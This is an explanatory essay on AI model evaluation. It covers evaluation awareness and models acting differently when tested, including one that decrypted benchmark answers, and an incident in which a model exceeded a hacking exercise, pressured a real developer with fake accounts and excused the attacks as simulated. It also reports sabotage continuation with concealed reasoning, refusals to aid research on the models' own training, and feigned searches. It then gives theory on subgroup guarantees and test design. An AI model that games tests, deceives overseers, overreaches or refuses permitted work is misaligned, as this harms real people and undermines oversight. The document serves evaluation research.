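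This may also explain why one sentence had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The sentence revealed both that the environment was a benchmark and that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is most of what a model needs to know to pass. Testing a sentence that mentioned only a benchmark could separate these effects.

In tests of ability, a model can score higher by recognising the test. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Someone who saw only the score would mistake these cases for successful searches.

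A model that believes nothing is real can behave much worse. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

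Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the evaluation. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain the attacks, and the claim that the targets were simulated may partly have been an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise testers to count such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the targets as simulated.

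### Better training or better detection?

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI investigated the incident. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this was due to improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Either could lower the rate of misbehaviour in a test. Awareness and good behaviour can also rise together without one causing the other, because developers tend to improve a model's general ability and its alignment training in the same release.

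Anthropic's own measurements show why the question is hard to settle. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the company had an investigator with access to the model's internals review transcripts of automated safety audits. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from Anthropic's report on the model:

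| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

This measure is closer to behaviour than a count of remarks about tests, because it requires a link to something the model did. But as cheema objects, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit's results. The audit would be very misleading if awareness had improved the model's behaviour in 43% of the transcripts, but much less so if the changes went in both directions or concerned only details.

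OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company supplements its fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use. In November, Hsu and Arnesen wrote that they were starting to directly track the gap between tests and real use.

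Tracking that gap requires records of real use, which a developer doesn't have before releasing a model. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that indirect measures have the same limitation, because checking whether a probe or a model's stated reasoning predicts the model's behaviour in deployment requires data from deployment. Testers can make tests more like real use by filtering out unrealistic prompts or, as in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, by replaying conversations that users had with an earlier model.

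## Can a guarantee cover every subgroup or every single input?

Even a test that imitates real use perfectly gives only an average, so a small group of users could still get mostly wrong answers. Theorists have proved some guarantees that cover every group in a large collection, and others that cover each input separately. They have also proved that some such guarantees are impossible.

### Hard inputs that all small programs share

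Suppose every fast program for some yes-or-no problem gets at least 1% of inputs wrong. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo proved the *hard-core lemma*, which shows that all these programs do little better than guessing on some fixed set of about 1% of inputs. Their failures therefore can't be spread so evenly that most of the programs get each input right.

The lemma concerns *circuits*, networks of logic gates that each handle inputs of one length. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Shimizu and Hirahara (2022), in *Hardness Self-Amplification from Feasible Hard-Core Sets*, give this version, in which all inputs are equally likely:

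Suppose every circuit of size s errs on at least a share δ of inputs. Then there is a set H, containing at least a share δ of inputs, such that every circuit of size up to about ε²δ²s errs on at least a share 1/2 − ε of H.

If δ and ε are both 1%, every circuit of the smaller size is wrong on at least 49% of H, but that size is roughly 100 million times smaller than the original. Thomas Holenstein later doubled the guaranteed size of H to a share 2δ of all inputs. No larger share can be guaranteed, because a circuit that guesses on 2% of inputs and gets the rest right has an error rate of exactly 1%.

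The lemma applies only to problems that no small circuit can solve. If a trained model errs on 1% of inputs, another model of the same size may get those inputs right.

### Forecasts that hold for every group in a collection

A bank can forecast loan repayment correctly on average and still treat a group badly. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical group in which half the members are certain to repay and the other half are certain not to. A forecast of 50% for everyone in the group is calibrated, since half of them do repay, but it doesn't distinguish those who will repay from those who won't.

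Their remedy, *multicalibration*, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. Let p(x) be the true probability for person x, and let α be the permitted error. For every group S in the collection and every forecast value v,

| average of p(x) over members of S with forecast v − v | ≤ α

The definition exempts up to a share α of each group, since some forecast values may apply to only a handful of people.

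The same definition applies to forecasts of a model's mistakes, with p(x) as the probability that the model answers x correctly. For the earlier model, which was 99% accurate but always wrong on S, a forecast of 99% for every answer is calibrated overall. But if S belongs to the collection and α is 5%, the forecast must be at most 5% on nearly all of S. The model still gets S wrong, but the low forecast gives its users a warning.

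The algorithm starts by giving everyone a forecast of 50%. Within each group, it collects the members with similar forecasts. If their average outcome is too far from their average forecast, it moves all their forecasts by the difference. Because groups overlap, correcting one can create errors in another, so the algorithm repeats these steps until no group needs a correction.

It must eventually stop, because each correction brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities. Moving the forecasts of a set with weight w by their average error d lowers the average squared distance from the truth by w·d². With everyone at 50%, that distance is at most 1/4. If every corrected set has a weight of at least 1% and an average error of at least 0.1, each correction removes at least 0.0001, so there can be at most 2,500 corrections, however many groups the collection contains. (This leaves out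 sampling error.)

The number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a million groups need about twice as many examples as a thousand. This makes multicalibration useful for subsets that nobody has noticed. The developers of a digit reader can cover fours with a closed top without suspecting them, as long as they choose a collection broad enough to include that group, such as all groups defined by a combination of four recorded features.

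Every correction changes which people share a forecast, so the algorithm keeps running new checks on the same data and could end up fitting chance patterns in it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues control this with methods from *differential privacy*, which limit how much any single example can affect the result.

### What the collection leaves out

The guarantee covers only groups with at least a minimum weight γ. The number of examples in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound grows as 1/γ^(3/2), so lowering γ from 10% to 0.1% multiplies that number by 1,000.

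The recorded data must also show which inputs belong to each group. If a grading system doesn't record who wrote each essay, and the text doesn't show it, no rule in the collection can pick out the essays that the judge model wrote.

Computing time also limits how many groups a guarantee can cover. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, because it has to look for errors in each of them. It can be faster for collections with a convenient structure. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the search is in general as hard as a learning problem known to be very difficult, and under standard cryptographic assumptions any algorithm's running time must grow as some power of the number of groups. Covering every group that an efficient program could recognise is therefore possible in principle but would take too long to compute.

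However, any existing forecaster can be made multicalibrated with almost no increase in its average squared error. If the corrections change its forecasts a lot, they make it more accurate.

### A proof of the lemma from multicalibration

Multicalibration came from research on fairness, but Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) used it in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* to prove a stronger hard-core lemma. For any yes-or-no function g, the forecasts of a multicalibrated forecaster divide the inputs into a small number of pieces, one for each forecast value. Within a piece, no test in the collection can do much better than treating g's values as repeated tosses of one biased coin.

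Suppose g is "yes" on 10% of the inputs in one piece and "no" on the other 90%. All the "yes" inputs and an equal number of randomly chosen "no" inputs form a set that makes up 20% of the piece. Because no test in the collection can separate the "yes" inputs from the "no" inputs, every simple program does little better than guessing on this set.

Combining the hard-core sets from all the pieces gives Impagliazzo's lemma with Holenstein's larger share. The new theorem also holds when g is easy, but then almost every piece is nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no", and the hard-core sets are very small. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) similarly derives a hard-core lemma for functions whose values are probabilities.

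The construction also shows that inputs that are hard for every simple program may have no simple description, unlike QuickSort's sorted lists. In the example, half the inputs in the hard-core set are "yes", compared with 10% of the piece. A test that recognised members of the set would therefore pick out inputs with a higher share of "yes", and multicalibration rules out any such test in the collection.

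### Why no useful interval covers each individual

A doctor may predict that a patient's blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 points, and mean that such predictions are right 95% of the time. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to ask which patients the 95% applies to.

*Split conformal prediction* gives ranges that contain the true result with a probability of at least 95%, on average over patients, whatever distribution they come from. A statistician fits a model to some past patients and uses it to predict the results of, say, 99 others. The statistician then uses the 95th smallest of the 99 errors as the margin on either side of each new prediction. If a new patient comes from the same distribution, their error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95%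 chance of falling within the margin.

Statements that are right for 95% of patients overall could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if there are few enough of them. Each patient would prefer a 95% guarantee for people with exactly their own age, history and symptoms. Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can provide this for every possible distribution, because any method that did would give prediction intervals of infinite average length at almost every input.

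This is because measurements such as weight vary continuously, so almost certainly no past patient matches the new one exactly. Without further assumptions, the data can't rule out a sudden jump in outcomes at this patient's measurements, and only an unlimited interval would cover every possible jump. The theorem doesn't apply to values that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. But most long prompts to a language model never recur, so a tester who wants a guarantee for one prompt has much the same difficulty.

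Barber and colleagues therefore tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One way to meet it is to use 99.5% intervals for everyone. The overall error is then at most 0.5%, so by the R/p limit the error in any such group is at most 0.5% divided by 10%, or 5%. For groups of 0.1%, the intervals would need 99.995% coverage and would usually be very wide. Barber and colleagues prove that if the groups can be anything at all, no method can produce essentially shorter intervals on average than lowering the overall error in this way.

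Intervals can be narrower when the groups come from a restricted class, such as patients within a certain distance of some reference case. How narrow they can be depends on how varied the class is. If a statistician instead assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes, coverage for each patient approaches the target as data accumulate.

### Replacing a difficult input with random ones

For certain problems, a program can avoid its own bad inputs without anyone knowing which they are. Take the function f(x) = 7x for whole numbers from 0 to 999, where only the last three digits of the result count. Suppose a program P calculates f correctly except on the ten multiples of 100. These make up 1% of the inputs and follow a short rule. For any number r,

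f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

where x + r also keeps only its last three digits. To find f(300), a user picks r at random, say 457, and runs P on 757 and 457. P outputs 299 and 199. The difference is 100, which is correct, although P gives a wrong answer for 300 itself.

Every r is equally likely, so r and x + r are each uniformly random inputs. P has a 1% chance of being wrong on each, and the probability that it is wrong on at least one is at most 2%, whatever x is. If the user repeats this three times with a new r and takes the majority answer, the result can be wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong. The probability of that is at most

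3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

The correction turns P's average-case guarantee into one that holds for every input, with the probability taken only over the random numbers that the user draws. The guarantee holds even if an adversary knows every mistake in P and chooses x accordingly. If P's error rate is below 25%, each attempt is right more than half the time, so the user can make the chance of a final error as small as they like by repeating the process.

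*Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) gives the general definition. A function is *random self-reducible* if its value at any input can be calculated from its values at several uniformly random inputs, and this calculation is faster than computing the function itself. The random inputs may depend on one another, as r and x + r do.

The user can even test P without knowing any correct answers. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proposed picking random inputs x and y and checking whether P(x) + P(y) equals P(x + y). *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) formalises this test for functions on strings of bits. A program that disagrees with every linear function on at least a share ε of inputs fails with probability at least proportional to ε. The test would accept a program that calculates 8x instead of 7x, so the user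 must also check that the corrected value at 1 is 7. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes how a user can discard programs that fail such a test and correct the few mistakes that may remain in the rest.

### Which problems allow this

The best-known example is the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. No fast method of calculating it is known. In 1991 Richard Lipton noticed that the permanent of any table A can be calculated from the permanents of random tables. If A has n rows and R is a random table of the same size, the permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n. Its values at n + 1 points therefore determine it everywhere, including at t = 0, where the table is A.

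When all arithmetic is modulo a large prime, each of the tables with t = 1, 2, …, n + 1 is uniformly random. A table with 20 rows takes 21 runs, so if the program is wrong on 1% of random tables, the combined result is wrong at most 21% of the time for any table. A majority vote over repeated attempts lowers that error rate further.

Shimizu and Hirahara prove a result of this kind for a counting problem. The input is a network whose points fall into three sets, and the task is to tell whether the number of triangles with a corner in each set is odd or even. If a small circuit is right on at least 51% of random networks, then some small circuit is right on every network. Researchers have also constructed self-correctors for certain problems thought to be much harder than those in NP. For NP-complete problems, Bogdanov and Trevisan's barrier makes such a method unlikely, at least when it chooses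 all its random inputs in advance.

Nobody knows how to do this for open-ended questions. The method needs random questions whose distribution doesn't depend on the original question, and an exact rule for computing the original answer from theirs, but no known rule gives the quality of one essay from the quality of other, random essays.

Paraphrasing a question doesn't meet the first requirement. A request to grade the judge's own essay still contains that essay, however the user words the request. If the model is always wrong on such requests, taking three votes won't correct the error. Rewording the essay itself may not be enough either, since traces of the original writer survived rewriting in *EvalDetectBench*.

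Where the method works, it also protects against planted rules. The model receives only random inputs, so a secret mark in the user's input never reaches it. The defence by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues builds on this idea.

### Checking one answer at a time

A user who can't correct a program may still be able to check its answers. In *program checking*, a method due to Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, a checker examines a program's output on a single input and accepts a wrong output only with small probability.

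Rūsiņš Freivalds found an especially simple way to check a program's answer C for the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) A and B. The checker picks a column r of random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two always agree. If even one entry of C is wrong, they differ with probability at least 1/2, because switching the digit of r that multiplies the wrong entry changes the two results by different amounts, so they can't agree for both values of that digit. After 20 rounds, a wrong product has less than a one in a million chance of passing. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the standard method of computing the product takes a billion multiplications, while each round of the check takes at most about three million.

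Checkers are a simple case of *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to take the prover's part. A *Self-Proving model* gives an answer and then tries to convince a fixed verifier V that the answer is correct. Two different guarantees apply. For every input x, every wrong answer y and every prover, however powerful,

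Pr[V accepts y] ≤ s

where s is a small number called the *soundness error*. This worst-case guarantee is a property of the verifier, and it doesn't depend on how anyone trained the model. The model's own guarantee is an average over a test distribution μ:

Pr[V accepts the model's answer to x, for x drawn from μ] ≥ β

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, the model supplies the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that (−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so none can be greater than 6. These checks reject every false claim, so the soundness error is zero. For example, a claim of 3 would fail because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

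The researchers trained small language models, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

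The last model failed to prove 4% of its answers. About 1.4% of all its answers were wrong, and the verifier rejected them all. The other 2.6% were correct, but the model couldn't prove them.

The R/p limit still applies to the unproved answers. If a rare family of inputs makes up less than 4% of the test distribution, the model might be unable to prove any of its answers in that family. But the user can see which answers lack a proof, whereas an ordinary accuracy score doesn't show where the mistakes are. In average-case complexity terms, the model is close to an errorless algorithm that sometimes outputs "I don't know".

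A user who keeps asking for new answers until one passes weakens the guarantee. If the soundness error is 1% and the model produces 100 wrong answers, the probability that at least one passes is up to 63%. Running the verifier several times on each answer makes the soundness error much smaller, which prevents this.

### How far verifiers can go

In principle, interactive proofs cover every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But the classical theory allows the prover unlimited computing time, which no language model has. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses *doubly-efficient* proofs, in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier's time is nearly proportional to the length of the input.

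Someone also has to write the verifier. Amit and colleagues train a separate model for each task, with a verifier designed for that task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) identifies hand-written verifiers as a limitation of this and related work, and studies trained verifiers. A trained verifier can handle less precise tasks, but testers can usually measure its reliability only on average.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) puts a person in the verifier's place. The person questions a language model, the prover, about a claim and accepts the claim after enough successful checks. If each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, the probability of accepting any particular false claim is below a chosen level, with no averaging over tasks. A judge model that agrees with people on average doesn't necessarily meet this condition, because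 a prover could exploit its known biases, including a preference for its own writing.

The main difficulty is finding checks that are strong enough. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with a list of requirements, of which the organiser checks one at random. If there are 50 requirements and the schedule violates only one, each check has a 2% chance of finding the violation. Reaching 95% confidence takes 149 random checks, far more than going through all 50 requirements. Freivalds' method is much stronger because a single wrong entry makes at least half of all possible checks fail.

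More checks also give a correct claim more chances to fail. If each round has a 99% chance that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly, a correct schedule gets through 149 rounds only about 22% of the time. The theory applies only to statements that are definitely true or false. In simulations on two sets of difficult exam questions, with language models in both roles, answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

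### Certifying the average itself

An interactive proof can also verify a test score. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, September 2026) studies how an auditor can verify a company's claim about its model when scoring each output is expensive. In the simplest protocol it describes, a spot check, the auditor draws a large random sample of inputs, the company scores the model's outputs on all of them, and the auditor rescores a few.

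Suppose the auditor wants to detect an accuracy figure that is inflated by one percentage point. To raise the sample average by that much, the company must falsify at least one score in a hundred. If the auditor rescores 300 outputs at random, the probability of finding a false score is about 95%, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. The sample must be much larger, around 10,000 inputs, because a smaller one wouldn't determine the accuracy to within a point. In general, to detect a discrepancy g, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² inputs but only needs to rescore on the order of 1/g outputs. Couteau and colleagues prove that neither number can be substantially smaller when the inputs come from real use. If a shared program generates the inputs, the auditor needs only about 1/g inputs as well.

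The protocol is less precise when graders honestly disagree. If the company's and the auditor's human graders give opposite verdicts on 2% of outputs, the protocol for this case can detect only discrepancies of more than four points.

Couteau and colleagues' protocols can certify accuracy, harmlessness or differences between named groups, but only as statistics over a stated distribution. The 99% accurate model that always fails on S would pass an audit of its accuracy. Its users could trust the certified 99% figure, but they could not tell from it whether a particular answer is correct.

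## How should tests be built to reach rare structured inputs?

Auditors can certify a model's accuracy on a particular group of inputs as well as on all inputs, but someone has to name the group first. Testers who can describe a rare subset can write cases for it, and the effort this takes doesn't depend on how rare the subset is.

### From a rule to a failure rate

Suppose a tutoring company wants to know how well a language model grades essays that the same model wrote. The testers could proceed as follows:

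1. State a rule that decides which inputs belong to the subset. Here, the prompt asks for a grade, and the tested model wrote the essay.
2. Generate cases that satisfy the rule, and vary everything the rule leaves open, such as the topic, the length and the wording of the request.
3. Pair each case with a control that differs only in the feature under study, such as an essay of similar quality by another author.
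4. Report the failure rate on the subset separately from the overall score.
5. To predict the failure rate in use, weight the subset by its expected share of real requests.

As an example of step 5, suppose the model misgrades 12% of its own essays and fails on 1% of all other requests. If a fifth of the company's requests are for the model to grade its own essays, the expected failure rate is 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 1%, or 3.2%. For a general chatbot where such requests make up 0.1% of the total, the expected failure rate is about 1.01%.

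The 12% describes the essays that the testers generated, and users' essays may be easier or harder to grade. Generated cases also tend to resemble one another. Suppose 300 cases come from templates with m cases each, and failures on cases from the same template have a correlation of ρ. For estimating a failure rate, the 300 are then worth roughly

300 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. In their benchmark of easy questions, Kelly and colleagues measured correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 between variants of the same question. At 0.20, 300 cases from ten templates are worth about 44 independent ones, and 300 cases from 100 templates are worth about 214.

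### Dividing 3,000 prompts

With 3,000 prompts, testers might draw 1,200 at random from ordinary use and assign 600 to each of three subsets, such as requests to grade the model's own essays, prompts that contain a sign that the model is being tested, and questions about the model's own answers. Each subset would have 300 cases and 300 controls.

The table shows upper limits on the failure rate if the model makes no mistakes in testing, calculated in the same way as the rule of three. The figures for 3,000 random prompts assume that each subset makes up 0.1% of the input distribution and that three of the prompts come from it.

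| What the limit covers | 3,000 random prompts | Divided budget | Divided budget, all four limits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use as a whole | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.36% |
| Each named subset | 63% | 1.0% | 1.45% |

Dividing the budget makes the limit for ordinary use two and a half times as high, but it lowers the limit for each subset from 63% to 1%. The last column is for testers who want to rely on all four limits at once. If each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one of the four is too low could be as high as 20%. The last column allows each limit only a 1.25% chance, which keeps the total to at most 5%.

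The 1,200 random prompts remain useful because they can expose failures that nobody thought to name. If the model always fails on some unnamed family with a weight of 0.25%, the sample has a 95% chance of including a case from it, but it could easily miss a rarer family.

### What a matched control adds

A high failure rate on a subset doesn't show that the feature that defines the subset caused the failures. To find out whether a sign of a test changes a model's behaviour, testers can run the same 300 prompts with and without a sentence that mentions a test. Suppose the model fails both versions of 60 prompts, passes both versions of 216, fails 20 only without the sentence, and fails 4 only with it.

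The failure rate is then 26.7% without the sentence and 21.3% with it. If these rates came from two unrelated sets of 300 prompts, a gap this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. But only the 24 prompts whose result changed carry information about the sentence. If the sentence had no effect, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split as uneven as 20 to 4 would have a probability of about 0.15%. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the differences in difficulty between prompts. (A further control, with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, would show whether any added sentence has the same effect.)

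Authorship is harder to isolate, since two essays never differ only in who wrote them. One solution is to have two models each write an essay and grade both. Suppose model A gives its own essay 8 points and B's essay 6, while B gives both essays 7. If both models value quality in the same way, subtracting B's preference for A's essay (zero points) from A's (two points) cancels out the difference in quality, and the remaining two points are the sum of the models' self-preferences. A third model's grades can show how much of the sum belongs to each.

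In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models sabotage AI safety research, varying one factor at a time. The factors were the research goal, the method, the degree of autonomy, and whether the research would change the tested model or another model. To make the research about another model, they replaced the tested model's name with "the experimental candidate model". They acknowledged that a model might still expect the candidate to replace it, so this change may not have fully removed the threat to the tested model.

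Another control changed during the test. Souly and colleagues used a language model to act out the scenarios and told it to look for misbehaviour. In the control scenarios, it sometimes rewrote harmless research to make it more troubling. For example, it changed a project to improve a model's mathematics into one to make the model do pupils' homework. The researchers had to create new controls without this pressure. They found no sabotage in any of four models, but two Claude models often refused to help, mainly because of the research's purpose. The work they declined included contributing to their own training or deployment.

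### Why it pays to know where the subset is

How hard it is to test a subset depends on whether testers can recognise and produce its members. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, analyses a related problem in training. A learner receives feedback as comparisons between two answers. The feedback is informative only on a subset of weight α, where it favours one answer with probability 1/2 + ε. Elsewhere, it is equally likely to favour either answer. The learner has to decide which of two possible worlds it is in, and the worlds differ only in which answers are better on the subset.

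Let γ be the average reward lost by choosing the wrong world. After n inputs, any learner's expected loss in at least one of the worlds is at least

(γ/4)·exp(−n·α·κ), where κ is about 8ε² for small ε

If an oracle reveals which inputs belong to the subset, a simple majority vote brings the expected loss down to η after an average of at most

log(γ/η) / (2αε²)

inputs. Gaikwad presents the oracle as a way to overcome the first bound, but both results have the same factor of 1/(αε²). In the proof, n counts every input the learner sees, including those for which it requests no feedback. The lower bound therefore also applies to learners who know exactly where the subset is. They still have to wait for its members to appear.

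They reduce the amount of feedback needed. Suppose α is 0.1% and feedback on the subset favours the better answer 60% of the time, so ε is 0.1. By the second formula, 230 comparisons from the subset are enough for the majority to be right with 99% probability. The table compares three testers. The first row isn't from the paper. It assumes that the tester pools all the votes, including the coin tosses, and that informative votes all point the same way.

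| What the tester can do | Inputs needed | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither recognise nor produce members | 230 million | 230 million |
| Recognise members among random inputs | 230,000 | 230 |
| Produce members on demand | 230 | 230 |

An imperfect detector adds to this work. If it misses half the inputs in the subset, the tester needs to start with twice as many inputs. If it catches them all but also flags 1% of other inputs, only about one in eleven flagged inputs belongs to the subset.

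The paper's description of the feedback needs a correction. In it, labels favour the better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other, but which answer is better also switches between the worlds. Suppose there are two answers, A and B. In the first world A is better and might receive 60% of the votes. In the second world B is better but receives only 40%, so A again receives 60%. The votes look the same in both worlds, so no amount of feedback can distinguish them. The formula for the oracle works if feedback favours the better answer in both worlds, but that feedback is only weak, not systematically biased as the paper describes it. Collecting more votes would not help if people consistently preferred the worse answer.

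Gaikwad's model also assumes that inputs arrive independently and that ε is the same throughout the subset. Feedback outside the subset is a coin toss, so ordinary inputs give no information about the subset. The model is therefore more pessimistic than the face-detection example, in which typical photographs reduced the number of rare ones needed. The paper outlines experiments but reports no results.

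### What different kinds of test can establish

Current methods obtain their inputs in different ways, so their results have different meanings.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay real conversations | How often common failures will occur in use | Failures too rare to appear in the replay |
| Search with automated auditors | That a failure is possible, and how models compare on the same scenarios | How often it occurs in use |
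| Start partway through misbehaviour | How often a model continues it | How often a model gets into that position |
| Build questions from earlier failures | Whether newer models are consistently right on them | Reliability on ordinary questions |

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes OpenAI's method. The researchers take a conversation that a user had with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Grader models then check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are a random sample, the researchers can use the share of bad replies directly as a forecast of the rate in use. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

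Across three releases, rates of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for an older test made from prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, however, replay's forecasts were no better on average than assuming that no rate would change from the previous model.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real product. When the researchers held these differences constant and changed only the source of the conversations, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

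Tasks that use software tools are harder to replay, because the results depend on files and services outside the conversation. In one experiment, a language model imitated the tools, and another model tried to pick out the real run from a pair. At first, it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, after the researchers gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services.

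Replay can also supply the shares that step 5 of a targeted test requires. A subset that makes up 0.1% of conversations will appear about 1,000 times in a sample of a million, which is enough to estimate its share. But a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in that sample at all. The researchers suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to cause trouble and then correcting for this, as in importance sampling. Replaying old conversations still can't reveal failures that depend on abilities or tools the earlier model didn't have.

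Outside testers don't have access to a company's records. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

### Searching with automated auditors

With Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026), testers can search for failures that ordinary conversations rarely produce. An auditor model receives a short description of a scenario, plays the user, and simulates the results of any tool calls. Judge models then score the conversation. This version had 181 scenario descriptions, 70 of them new. Two auditor models each ran every scenario once, giving 362 conversations per tested model.

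An auditor can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different approach, for instance if the tested model refuses to take part. This makes the search more effective but the results harder to interpret. If a model misbehaves in 10% of attempts and the auditor makes five independent attempts, the model will misbehave in at least one of them 41% of the time. Souly and colleagues therefore reported separate results for the last attempt, any attempt and the average over all attempts.

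Even the average score doesn't measure how often a model fails in use. Anthropic points out that absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could provoke the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. Comparisons between models on the same scenarios are more meaningful. Testers can also use the search to estimate a failure rate indirectly. If it finds a dozen failures, they can guess what the failing inputs have in common, write the guess as a rule and generate 300 new cases from it. The failure rate on the new cases is an unbiased estimate for that generator, provided that the testers leave out the original dozen and keep every new case, however the model responds.

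To make the tests less obvious, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages before it is sent. If a message seems implausible, the auditor has to rewrite it. With both changes, Claude models mentioned being tested a median of 47.3% less often, compared with 21.7% for the new scenarios alone and 37.2% for the classifier alone. Nobody has measured how much the changes affect a model's unstated awareness of being tested.

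Making the tests more realistic meant that opportunities for misbehaviour came later and among more routine material, so some models didn't notice them. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, and Anthropic considers missed opportunities a likely explanation. A lower score on the new version therefore doesn't always mean better behaviour. Anthropic has since released an add-on called Dish, which can run the tests with a model's real system prompt and supporting software.

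### Starting partway through misbehaviour

If a model almost never begins to misbehave, testers can start it partway through the misbehavior. In UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, researchers had a separate model write realistic sabotage attempts, including the reasoning behind them. They cut these off at various points and presented them to the tested model as its own earlier work. Then they checked whether it exposed and corrected the sabotage or actively continued it.

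| Model | Sabotage without prompting | Actively continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | none found | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none found | 0% |

The middle column comes from 297 scenarios in which the models started from scratch. On those results alone, the four models look identical. The continuation test revealed differences between them. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in that test, its output concealed what its reasoning revealed, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

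The 7% is conditional on a session starting with sabotage by another model. If one research session in 100,000 started that way, Mythos Preview would continue the sabotage in about 0.7 sessions per million, but the study doesn't estimate how often such sessions occur. Another model wrote the first part of each session, and the tested model might never reach that point by itself. The method of levels instead starts from states that the tested model reached. UK AISI suggests that models which continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in untested situations, but says the relationship is unclear.

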